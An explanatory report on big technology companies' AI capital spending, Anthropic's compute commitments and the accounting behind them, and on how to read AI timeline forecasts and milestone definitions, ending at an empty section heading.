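# AI investment and forecasts of when AI will transform the economy

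## What is being bought and what is being forecast

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people otherwise do by thinking, such as writing programs, answering questions or drafting documents. Companies build and run the most capable AI systems on very large numbers of specialized chips, and they spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on the chips and the buildings around them. In *Follow the CAPEX*, the investor and blogger Fitzgerald (2026) added up the planned 2026 capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Microsoft and Meta and got $720–740 billion. Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. Not all of it goes to AI. Amazon said only that most of its $220 billion is for its cloud-computing division.

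The companies are spending this money before anyone knows when AI will change most industries, and forecasts of that change differ by about 70 years. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027. AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave machines a 50% chance of being able to take over every occupation by 2098, according to the Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026). Part of this gap reflects real disagreement about how fast AI will improve. But AI that replaces a few thousand researchers and machines that can replace everyone are different events, and a good part of the dispute over dates comes from confusing such events.

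### Chips, buildings and power

Most of the capex goes into data centers, the warehouse-like buildings that hold computers, and the machines that fill them, according to Bloomberg's *Meta, Microsoft Test Investors With AI-Fueled Spending Surge* (2025). The most expensive machines contain graphics processing units and similar chips, which do many simple calculations at once. Fitzgerald quotes a breakdown that Alphabet gave investors in October 2026. About 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure from July to September went to servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years, and 35% went to data centers, which last seven to 40 years. The company therefore has until about 2032 to recover the cost of a server it installed in late 2026, whichever forecast of AI turns out to be right. A data center that opened at the same time could still be in use in the 2060s.

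Electricity and rented space often appear in company accounts as spending commitments, which are signed obligations to buy or lease in the future and do not yet count as capex. Alphabet, for example, has signed multiyear agreements for energy and leases. Meta has promised a fifth of the expected $41 billion cost of data center projects in Louisiana and Texas, and will not start paying rent on them until 2028 and 2029.

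The finished data centers supply compute, the computing capacity used to train and run AI models. To train a model, engineers feed enormous quantities of text and other data into computers, which adjust billions of the model's internal numbers step by step to improve its answers. Running the finished model for customers, called inference, requires new calculation for every question and task. A company pays to train a model once, but its inference costs grow with use. S&P Global (2026) reported an expectation that inference will eventually bring in more revenue than training, though inference is not cheap either. Meta told investors in October 2026 that its Muse models are very compute-intensive to run, and that it expects to make them more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year.

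Training compute can bring forward the date when a new ability first exists, while inference compute limits how many people and companies can use an existing one. Alphabet breaks down its spending by type of asset, so its figures don't show how much of the new capacity will go to training and how much to inference, and much of the equipment can be used for either.

### Capability, use and economic effect

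*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organization RAND, distinguishes three stages that phrases like "the arrival of AI" combine. First, a system gains a capability, probably inside the company that built it. The capability then comes into wide use as companies build it into their products and routines, a process economists call diffusion. Finally, the economic effect begins when productivity, jobs or growth measurably change.

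Electricity took decades to spread and to raise productivity. Central power stations opened in New York and London in 1882. Inc. Russia reported that the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, comparing AI with electricity, said that only half of factories and homes used electricity in the 1920s. According to research that Sarma and colleagues cite, productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electric power. A forecaster in 1880 could therefore have correctly dated the arrival of electricity to either 1882 or the 1920s, depending on whether they meant the capability or its widespread use.

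Researchers disagree about whether AI will take as long. Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming the same delays, because software reaches its users over the internet and a sufficiently capable AI might help people put it to work. ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI launched in late 2022, had 100 million users within two months. Acemoglu thinks AI could spread even more slowly than electricity did, because companies have to divide tasks anew between people and models and retrain their staff, and he does not yet see AI in the productivity statistics. ChatGPT's early growth is weak evidence against his view, because opening an account takes a minute, while reorganizing an insurance office around a new tool can take years.

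Computer scientists usually forecast what AI will be able to do, and economists usually forecast its economic effects. Sarma and colleagues point out that a researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be correct. Writers on AI risk also consider other events. Zvi Mowshowitz, in the newsletter thezvi, includes the time until AI does AI research without human involvement and the time until human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

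It helps to identify which stage a disagreement over dates concerns. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares the expectations of staff at the AI company Anthropic with those of US adults in general. The groups were far apart on capability, with 91% of the staff and 39% of the public expecting AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. They were much closer on what would follow. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Anthropic's employees have a stake in the subject, and the survey measured beliefs about unemployment rather than unemployment itself, but the result suggests that the public and the staff differ more over what AI will be able to do than over the consequences for jobs.

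### The milestones

Many forecasters talk about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do almost everything a person can. The term is too vague to forecast a date for. Lifland's group, a research organization that forecasts AI, has largely dropped it, and AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses narrower milestones, each with a test. The table compares the model's tests for AC, SAR and TED-AI with two older milestones, HLMI and transformative AI.

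| Milestone | What has to be true | Limit on cost |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | A leading AI company could remove all its human programmers and still advance as fast as it would with human programmers and no AI | 5% of the company's compute |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | The AI passes the AC test, and also plans and interprets experiments as well as a staff on which everyone matches the company's top researcher | 1% of the company's compute for the research work |
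| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, the AI could fully automate 95% of US jobs that people do remotely | Half of the country's AI compute for any tenth of those jobs |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Machines, unaided, do every task better than human workers | Cheaper than human workers |
| Transformative AI | AI changes the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did | None |

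AC covers one occupation at one kind of company. SAR is harder because it also requires research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running and learning from the results. A company could reach either milestone without changing how hospitals or banks work. Both matter to economic forecasts mainly because a company with a SAR might use it to build better AI quickly.

TED-AI covers work far beyond the AI industry, but its test allows a lot of compute. If half of the country's AI compute is enough to do a tenth of remote jobs, all of it could do about a fifth. A system could pass the test even if automating the other four-fifths would require more chips or models that use less compute. The construction boom therefore directly affects the dates, because the number of data centers would help determine how long wide use lags behind capability.

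HLMI is a higher bar still, since "every task" includes plumbing and nursing, and the machines must also cost less than human workers. The term has more than one definition, however, so it is worth checking which one a forecaster means. Sarma and colleagues list an older, much less demanding definition under the same name, AI that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human".

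Even with the definition settled, the wording of a question can move the answer by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) describes a 2023 survey in which researchers gave 2047 as the even-odds date for HLMI and 2116 for the full automation of every occupation. Sarma and colleagues attribute part of the difference to deployment, which they think full automation requires. But AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, defines full automation by when machines "could be built" to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people, which concerns capability rather than deployment. Machines that can do every task can do the tasks that make up every occupation, so the two dates should be close together. The 69-year gap is better read as a sign that many respondents had not thought the question through.

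Transformative AI is the only term in the table defined by its economic effect, so forecasting its arrival requires predicting both AI's capabilities and how quickly they spread through the economy. Some forecasters set a numerical threshold, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, which would take an economy growing at about 2% a year to 20%. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) modeled an extreme case in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and growth reaches 15% a year. They call these effects transformative, although growth stays below the tenfold threshold. Transformative AI could therefore arrive before HLMI, while humans still do more than half of cognitive work.

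### How to read a dated forecast

A forecaster who is unsure of a date spreads probability over many years and then reports a few points from the spread. The median is the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. The forecaster would find it surprising but possible for the event to happen before the 10% date or after the 90% date. In December 2025 Lifland's dates for AC, published by AI Futures Project, were mid-2027 (10%), mid-2032 (50%) and 2085 (90%). The late half of that spread is about ten times as long as the early half. This is common in forecasts of new technology, because an event can come only a little sooner than expected but much later, or never. By November 2026 Lifland thought SAR, the harder milestone, would probably arrive in 2027, near the 10% date Lifland had given for AC less than a year earlier.

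The median is easy to confuse with the single likeliest year, which statisticians call the mode. An invented forecast for some milestone shows how far apart they can lie:

| When it happens | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 15% | 25% |
| 2029 | 12% | 37% |
| 2030 | 8% | 45% |
| 2031 | 6% | 51% |
| 2032 | 5% | 56% |
| 2033–2040 | 16% (2% a year) | 72% |
| 2041–2060 | 18% (0.9% a year) | 90% |
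| After 2060, or never | 10% | 100% |

The forecaster's most likely year is 2028, but the cumulative probability does not pass 50% until late 2031. A headline could accurately report either year. The forecaster gives 2028 only a 15% chance, and so thinks it will probably be wrong. The forecast has no average date because it assigns some probability to "never".

Newspapers made this mistake in January 2026. The AI Futures Project had published a scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025, when its authors considered 2027 the most likely year. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, then had a median of 2028, and Lifland had a median of 2031. The group released a new model that December. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) explains that articles in the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and elsewhere compared the new model's central estimate with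 the most likely year from the old forecast and reported a delay. Kokotajlo's median had moved to the end of 2030, two to three years later than before, but comparing the new estimate with 2027 doesn't measure that change.

Forecasts also depend on how the question is framed. AI Impacts asked some researchers when a milestone would reach a given probability, and others how probable it would be by a given year. Both questions draw on the same beliefs and should produce the same curve, but according to Sarma and colleagues, changes of framing alone can shift estimates for the same milestone by 10 to 15 years. A five-year difference between two surveys that used different questions is therefore weak evidence that their respondents hold different beliefs.

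Finally, most forecasts hold only under conditions that headlines tend to drop. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) excludes pandemics, nuclear war, government or self-imposed slowdowns, and serious supply chain disruptions. The group's August 2026 dates, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), apply if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Lifland and colleagues assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown" for their 2027 date, but in the same article they urge the industry to pause, and the forecast would no longer apply if companies did so.

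A conditional forecast becomes an unconditional one when each scenario is weighted by its probability. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance of arriving before 2028 if nobody slows down, but only a 10% chance if there is a slowdown, and puts the chance of a slowdown at 25%. The overall chance is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 10%, or 47.5%, which is slightly below even odds although the forecaster's opinion of the technology has not changed.

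## Company accounts: what has been spent and promised

Capital expenditure by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta was about $250 billion in 2024 and about $410 billion in 2025. They plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, a little over 2% of US gross domestic product (GDP), which is somewhat more than $30 trillion. The percentage only gives a sense of scale, because the companies also build data centers abroad and import much of their equipment.

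The 2024 figure of about $250 billion comes from Fitzgerald's calculation that the $210 billion the four companies spent from July to September 2026 was 84% of their spending in all of 2024. Fortune (2026) put the 2024 total at just over $200 billion. Part of the difference may come from finance leases, long leases that accounting rules treat much like buying on credit, which some tallies count as capex and others leave out. The choice makes little difference for Amazon's latest quarter. Fitzgerald, who includes them, got $78.7 billion, and *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026) gave $77.3 billion.

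The table shows capex by company, in billions of dollars. Fitzgerald gives growth rates rather than amounts for 2025, so the first column is calculated from those rates. Each of Microsoft's two quarterly figures is the four-company total minus the other three companies' figures.

| Company | July–Sept 2025 | July–Sept 2026 | 2026 forecast in January | 2026 forecast in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
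| Amazon | 36 | 79 | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 24 | 51 | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 35 | 45 | 140 or more | 170 |
| Meta | 19 | 35 | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Total | 114 | 210 | 630–660 | 720–740 |

Fitzgerald's tally leaves out Oracle, whose financial year ends in May. Microsoft's year ends in June, so its $170 billion may not cover the same 12 months as the other forecasts.

A company's forecast of its own spending, called guidance, can change for reasons unrelated to demand for AI. Microsoft cut its guidance by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late delivering data center capacity. Part of the 2026 total also has not been spent yet. The four companies had spent about $515 billion by the end of September. To meet their guidance, Alphabet and Meta would together have to spend $112–132 billion in the last three months of the year, compared with $86 billion in the previous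 three.

### Commitments of more than $3 trillion

Companies disclose their spending commitments in notes to their accounts. In late October 2026, Bloomberg added up these commitments for the five hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data-center networks, and got more than $3 trillion, according to *AI 基建掀起军备竞赛*, a Chinese news report from ITHome. About $1.3 trillion is rent on leases that have not yet begun, and the other $1.9 trillion is for purchases such as equipment and energy.

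Alphabet accounts for about a third of the total. At the end of September it had $924 billion of purchase commitments and $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had not started, a sum nearly eight times as large as a year earlier. Some of these contracts run past 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). Meta has promised more than $800 billion, which leaves roughly $1.3 trillion for Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle together.

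Some of this money is not for AI. Meta's figure includes parts for consumer gadgets made by its Reality Labs division, and Amazon and Alphabet include licenses for content. Alphabet also buys some equipment to resell. Sales of the AI chips it designs, called TPUs, contributed significantly to the growth of its cloud business from July to September, according to TechCentral.ie's *Shares in Google owner Alphabet plummet on profit miss, ad slowdown* (2026). A chip that Alphabet buys from a manufacturer and resells counts as inventory, not capex.

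Bloomberg's count is too low in other respects. It leaves out existing debt and leases that have already begun, and its figures for Microsoft's purchases date from the end of June. It covers only American companies, so it excludes whatever Chinese companies have promised.

The contracts vary widely in length, so the total is hard to compare with annual capex. Slightly less than half of Meta's commitments are data center leases with terms of up to 30 years. Rent of $400 billion spread evenly over 30 years would be about $13 billion a year, roughly a tenth of Meta's 2026 capex. Shorter leases would make the early payments larger. Payment for servers may come due within a year or two.

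The total has grown quickly, though not quite as quickly as the headlines suggest, because part of the increase comes from adding Oracle. The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI* (2026) reported Bloomberg's previous count, from July, which left Oracle out. Alphabet's purchase commitments have also grown, from $72.5 billion in 2025 to $707 billion by the summer, according to a Morgan Stanley analysis in Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026). They have since risen to $924 billion, an increase larger than Alphabet's capex for 2026.

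### How a lease stays off the balance sheet

A balance sheet lists what a company owns and owes on a particular day. Under American accounting rules, a tenant adds a lease to its balance sheet when the lease begins, which is normally when the owner makes the building available. Before that, the tenant reports the promise only in a note to its accounts.

Meta's fifth of the cost of the Texas project and Hyperion, its data center project in Louisiana, is about $8 billion. Outside investors, who own the rest, pay about $33 billion. A company generally does not put a project's buildings and debts on its own balance sheet if it owns a small share and does not control the project, so most of the cost will appear in other people's accounts until the rent starts. Even Meta's own share is hard to trace. Fitzgerald, who follows these accounts every quarter, did not know whether it would appear as capex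 or another item on the balance sheet.

When a lease begins, the tenant records a debt smaller than the total rent, because money due later is worth less than money due now. If a company agreed to pay $1 billion a year for 15 years, the note to its accounts would show $15 billion. At an interest rate of 6%, the debt recorded at the start of the lease would be about $9.7 billion. Likewise, the $1.3 trillion of future leases would add less than $1.3 trillion to the hyperscalers' debts, even if they all began tomorrow.

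Morgan Stanley's analysts explained that a developer can borrow against a long lease signed by a hyperscaler with a good credit rating, and use the loan to build the data center before the lease begins and before the hyperscaler pays or records anything. They counted about $2.8 trillion of commitments outside the balance sheets of seven companies (the five hyperscalers and the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom), compared with $770 billion of debts and leases on them. A promise to pay rent is not quite the same as a debt, since the tenant gets computing capacity in return and might be able to renegotiate. But anyone judging the scale of the boom from reported debts alone would miss most of it.

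### What Anthropic has promised

AI developers make many of the promises that data center builders rely on. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had to describe its contracts in the prospectus for its November 2026 share sale. The amended prospectus lists $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). It also gives the amount due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, and the amount expected by the end of 2030. The other amounts in the table are calculated from these figures by subtraction.

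| Period | Obligations | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026–September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
| October 2027–December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031–2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |

Many of the contracts Anthropic has signed will have ended by the mid-2030s, and it can sign more, so the lower average after 2030 does not mean that it plans to use less compute then.

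Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion from July to September 2026, or $68 billion a year at that pace. Its computing obligations for the following year are about as large, before staff and other costs. It also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available bank credit, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026), so it could survive a bad year. It could not pay the $117 billion a year that follows without much higher revenue or a great deal of new funding.

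Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculated that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. At most 27% of that went to running Claude for paying customers, and at least $5.9 billion went to training, research and the company's own use of its models. Revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, which Anthropic connects with capacity it bought 12 to 18 months earlier. The ratio is also high partly because customers wanted more than Anthropic could supply, and the company warns that margins may fall when new machines arrive before the revenue they are meant to bring in.

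Earlier articles gave very different totals for the same contracts. The first public version of the prospectus, in October, left the total blank, so journalists added up the parts. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) put the total at $542–567 billion, and Tom's Hardware put it at $782–807 billion. The parts can't simply be added, because some are minimum payments, some maximums and some estimates. The terms for leaving early also vary, as five of the largest contracts show.

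| Supplier | Amount | Ends | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leases of TPUs) | About $161.2 billion | Five years after each lease begins | Only after a default |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Yes, with 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | July 2033 | Only if Google breaks the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | April 2036 | Only if Amazon breaks the contract |
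| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | Only if Microsoft breaks the contract or fails to deliver |

The SpaceX contract is much less binding than its headline amount suggests. At full delivery it costs about $3.1 billion a month. If Anthropic gave notice as soon as the last fixed period ended in March 2027, it would owe at most about $28 billion from October 2026 on. SpaceX can also cancel, which would leave Anthropic without the computers. Most of the other contracts are more binding. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026), Reuters worked from a confidential draft that put the total at $518 billion, and reported that Anthropic either could not cancel about 80% of the spending or would have to pay it even if it didn't use the capacity.

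Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at a conference in December 2025 that the company has to order computing capacity years before it knows how much revenue the capacity will produce. Ordering too little would send customers to competitors, and ordering too much could leave it unable to pay. He said Anthropic therefore plans around a low-growth scenario that it expects to exceed about nine times in ten. If it still plans this way, its contracts reflect a cautious view of its future revenue, but it signed most of them after he spoke. Its minimum purchase commitments, excluding equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion six months later.

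OpenAI has filed a prospectus confidentially but has not published it, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the company will not sell shares to the public in 2026. Outsiders have to infer what it has promised to spend from its suppliers' accounts. Cloud companies report a backlog, which is the value of signed contracts they have not yet fulfilled. OpenAI and Anthropic account for more than $1 trillion of the roughly $2 trillion backlog at Oracle, Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*, an article from an engineering society. Anthropic's minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft come to about $269 billion, so most of the trillion is probably OpenAI's.

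### Following one dollar through the books

The hyperscalers' $3 trillion, the cloud backlog of $2 trillion and Anthropic's $900.9 billion cannot meaningfully be added together, because the same computers appear in all three totals. For example, if an AI developer agrees to pay a cloud company $100 for computing over five years, the cloud company might order $60 of servers from a chip company to supply it, and the chip company might order $20 of memory chips. The three amounts add up to $180, but they all go toward the same $100 of computing.

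| Company | Entry in its accounts | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Spending commitment | $100 |
| Cloud company | Backlog | $100 |
| Cloud company | Purchase commitment, then capex on delivery | $60 |
| Chip company | Purchase commitment | $20 |
| Chip company | Revenue on delivery | $60 |
| Memory maker | Revenue on delivery | $20 |

The entries add up to $360, although the developer will pay only $100 and the servers cost $60. Counting the cloud company's purchase commitment in 2026 and its capex in 2027 as separate spending would add another $60. Each entry is correct, but each measures something different. Capex comes closest to measuring how much equipment companies are installing now. The developer's commitment measures what it expects to need and believes it can pay for.

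Morgan Stanley's total includes some of this double counting, because it counts both the hyperscalers' orders for Nvidia chips and Nvidia's orders for the parts to make them. Bloomberg's total avoids that overlap by leaving out the chip companies. But it overlaps with Anthropic's obligations, because Google, Amazon and Microsoft need buildings and machines to fulfill their contracts with Anthropic.

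In October 2026, Anthropic's suppliers and several financial companies announced a $63 billion arrangement. Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone finance a new company, which buys chips and networking equipment from Broadcom and leases them to Anthropic from 2027. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers the difference between 72.5% of the outstanding amount and whatever the equipment sells for. For example, if $50 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $16.25 billion and the lenders would lose $13.75 billion. Broadcom could have to pay up to about $43 billion.

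A deal for one set of machines therefore creates loans for the banks, debt for the new company, a lease obligation for Anthropic, and both revenue and a possible loss for Broadcom. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, the analyst newsletter capefearadvisors traced an earlier deal of this kind, with about $35 billion of debt, through the filings of four companies other than Anthropic. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, noted that such guarantees may make each lender safer while concentrating risk in the financial system as a whole.

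Suppliers also help their customers pay. Under a deal from March 2026, Anthropic may cover some of its lease payments by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion of convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. The interest rate is 9%, or 13% if Anthropic misses revenue targets. If Anthropic uses this option, Broadcom will be lending it money to rent Broadcom's own chips. Forlini points out that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all suppliers, investors, competitors and customers of Anthropic. Their sales to Anthropic are real, but they are weaker evidence of demand for AI than the same sales to a hospital chain or a bank would be.

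The forecasts along this chain are also linked. Two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, account for about half of the cloud backlog, and cloud companies order chips partly based on that backlog. If the two developers have overestimated their future revenue, the cloud companies, chip companies and memory makers have all relied on the same mistake. Their matching plans may therefore reflect only a few independent opinions about how soon AI will pay off.

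### Prices, chip counts and the AI share

Higher spending does not always buy proportionally more compute. The four companies spent 84% more from July to September 2026 than a year earlier. If the price of a given amount of computing power had risen by 20%, for example because memory became more expensive, they would have bought only 53% more of it. If newer chips had instead delivered 30% more computing power per dollar, they would have bought 139% more. The accounts are consistent with either. (Both calculations ignore the money that went into buildings, which add no compute until someone fills them with machines.)

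This makes changes in guidance hard to interpret. With its first-quarter results, Meta (2026) raised its forecast for the year's capex from $115–135 billion to $125–145 billion. The new range alone is not enough to tell whether Meta had decided to buy more machines or expected to pay more for the same ones. Prices also affect Anthropic's spending. According to its prospectus, the company rents extra compute for short periods when customers want more than its long-term contracts can supply, and this typically costs more per unit.

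Analysts can check a company's spending figures by using chipmakers' sales and the company's own statements to estimate how many chips it received, then multiplying by a price. Alphabet's 65% share for servers and networking equipment comes to up to about $33 billion from July to September. If a chip and the equipment around it cost $50,000 (an invented price), that would buy up to 660,000 chips. If an estimate based on chipmakers' sales came to only 300,000, that would suggest that prices were higher, that Alphabet bought many ordinary servers, or that it paid for machines before they arrived.

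Power capacity provides a second check that does not depend on prices. The capefearadvisors newsletter lists a 20-year lease on about 401 megawatts of capacity in Kentucky among the deals that supply Anthropic. If each chip, with its cooling and networking, drew 2 kilowatts, the site could run about 200,000 of them. Anthropic's prospectus doesn't give the company's power use or the split of its compute among the four kinds of chips it rents, so outsiders have to estimate its total power use site by site.

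Chip counts can also mislead, because the company that owns a chip is often not the one that uses it. Anthropic has committed to using up to a million of Google's chips, and an analyst could reasonably assign them to Google, to Anthropic or to the company that leases them out. Assigning them to more than one company would count them more than once, the same mistake as adding up the dollar totals. Counts by owner are better for comparing with capex, while counts by user are better for judging how much compute a developer has to build its next model.

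No hyperscaler reports how much of its capex goes to AI. Amazon comes closest, reporting that about 65% of its capex from July to September went to its cloud division, AWS. But AWS also runs ordinary websites and databases, and Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors that customers who spend more on AI also buy more of these older services. It is unclear whether a server bought to meet that demand should count as AI spending.

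Many published figures for AI investment include all capital spending. Morales (2026), in *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure*, reported in July that the four companies would spend another $745 billion in 2026. That was the top of their combined guidance for all capex, including the roughly one third of Amazon's spending that goes to its shops, warehouses and other businesses outside the cloud.

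## Projected spending and what could stop it

Forecasters expect the largest technology companies to spend more than $1 trillion on capex in 2027. The highest forecast comes from TrendForce, a Taiwanese firm that studies the server industry, which expects nine companies to spend over $1.5 trillion, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Two credit-rating agencies count six companies each. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* includes SpaceX, and Moody's includes the specialist cloud company CoreWeave, as the Italian news site Key4biz's *Investimenti AI a oltre 1.000 miliardi di dollari nel 2027* reported. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* counts only the five hyperscalers and puts their spending at $1.1–1.2 trillion in each year from 2027 to 2030.

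| Forecaster | Companies | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrendForce | Five hyperscalers, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu | $957 billion | Over $1.5 trillion |
| S&P Global Ratings | Five hyperscalers, SpaceX | – | Over $1.3 trillion |
| Vanguard | Five hyperscalers | $777 billion | About $1.1 trillion |
| Moody's | Five hyperscalers, CoreWeave | Over $800 billion | Over $1 trillion |

The totals also differ because forecasters count different payments and cover different periods. FactSet (2026), a financial data company, put the five hyperscalers' cash capex at more than $690 billion for their 2026 financial years. The companies' guidance for calendar 2026 came to nearly $800 billion with finance leases and customers' prepayments included. Most of the roughly $100 billion gap comes from these differences, not from disagreement about how much the companies will build.

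### How forecasters build a projection

Most projections start with the companies' own guidance for the current year. Analysts at banks and brokers then estimate later years, company by company, and data firms average the results into a "consensus". Vanguard's chart and S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) both show such a consensus. S&P's figures put spending by the five hyperscalers at another $5.3 trillion by 2030, and Vanguard's figures for 2026 to 2030 add up to $5.4 trillion. The close match is weak confirmation, since both totals average the same kind of forecast, probably from many of the same analysts.

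Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) used the consensus to estimate AI spending alone. Its economists started from $794 billion for the US hyperscalers and subtracted what those companies spent in 2022, assuming that nearly all the growth since then has gone to AI. They then added private companies and firms in Asia and elsewhere, and where possible left out finance leases that another company might already have counted as hardware. The total was about $1 trillion worldwide, including $581 billion in the United States. Estimates from suppliers' profits and from government and trade statistics were nearly the same. The subtraction is the weakest step, because demand for ordinary cloud services has also grown since 2022.

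Spending projections can rise because prices rise, even if companies don't plan to buy more machines. In August 2026 TrendForce expected its nine companies to spend nearly 50% more in 2027 than in 2026, according to Evertiq's *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026* (2026). It later raised the figure to 60% because of rising server prices, component shortages, and suppliers wanting payment in advance, according to *研調：2027年 CSP 資本支出總額破1.5兆美元* from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. TrendForce expects shipments of AI servers to grow by almost 36% in 2027 while their total value rises from $479 billion to nearly $920 billion. The average server would therefore cost about 41% more, partly because the machines are better and partly because prices are higher.

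Recent forecasts have been much too low. TrendForce's *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* (2025) covered eight companies, and a year later the firm's figure for 2026 was $957 billion. Adding ByteDance explains only a small part of the increase. In December 2025 Fortune (2025) reported a Bank of America forecast that hyperscaler capex would reach $632 billion by 2029, a level the companies will pass this year. Dow Jones' *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates* (2026) found that analysts had raised their estimates for the five companies' 2027 financial years by an average of 183%, compared with 33% for a typical year in the past decade. Estimates for Alphabet rose from $82 billion to $301 billion.

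This record makes it hard to trust the consensus forecast that spending will level off after 2027, and analysts who didn't foresee the increase might also fail to predict a decline. FactSet noted that analysts keep moving the date of peak growth further out. S&P Global Ratings generally assumes that AI revenue will accelerate and capex growth will slow from 2028, but this is an input to its models, so it isn't evidence that spending will slow. JPMorgan also expects AI capex to level off in 2028, after nearly doubling to $1.4 trillion in 2027, according to *Moody's* (2026), an article in the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος.

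### When capex overtakes cash flow

Until recently the hyperscalers paid for data centers out of the cash their businesses generated. What remains of that operating cash flow after cash capex is called free cash flow. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends, fitted constant growth rates to the five companies' quarterly accounts from April 2023 to March 2026. Operating cash flow was growing by about 23% a year and capex by about 70%. If F is today's cash flow and C is today's capex, the two are equal after t years when

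F × 1.23^t = C × 1.70^t

and solving for t gives

t = ln(F / C) / ln(1.70 / 1.23)

The denominator is about 0.324. *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years* (Murugaboopathy, 2026) gives a Reuters analysis in which the five companies generated about $421 billion and spent about $277 billion in the first nine months of 2025. The ratio is 1.52, so the formula gives 1.3 years. Counting from the middle of those nine months, the lines should have crossed in about September 2026. Epoch AI's own fit put the crossing around the third quarter of 2026, with a range from the second to the fourth quarter depending on where the fit started.

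The crossing happened roughly when expected. From January to September 2026 the five companies spent $556.9 billion and generated $542.9 billion, the first such shortfall in data going back to 2011. CryptoPotato's *Big Tech Spent $230B on AI* reported a Binance Research estimate that they spent $230 billion and generated $199 billion from July to September, which implies a small surplus in the first half of the year.

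Epoch AI's dates for individual companies were less accurate. Its trend lines had free cash flow turning negative at Alphabet in early 2027 and at Meta in the third quarter of 2027, but both were already negative by the third quarter of 2026. Alphabet's was minus $9.1 billion, according to China National Radio's *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026), and a $5.2 billion payment for a European Union fine made up more than half of that. Amazon's was about minus $33.5 billion. Microsoft's was still positive, at $18.6 billion, partly because it relies more on finance leases, which involve little cash at signing.

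The formula is sensitive to how fast capex grows. If capex had grown by 40% a year instead of 70%, the crossing would have taken about 3.2 years from the same starting point. The formula also treats the two growth rates as independent, although the spending is supposed to bring in cash eventually. All five hyperscalers are profitable, and a company with negative free cash flow can still be profitable because accountants spread the cost of a server over its life as depreciation instead of charging it all in the year of purchase.

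Even so, the shortfall could grow quickly. Capex and cash flow were both about $740 billion a year when capex overtook cash flow. A year later, at Epoch AI's growth rates, capex would be about $1.26 trillion and cash flow about $910 billion, so the companies would have to find about $350 billion elsewhere.

### Debt, shares and guarantees

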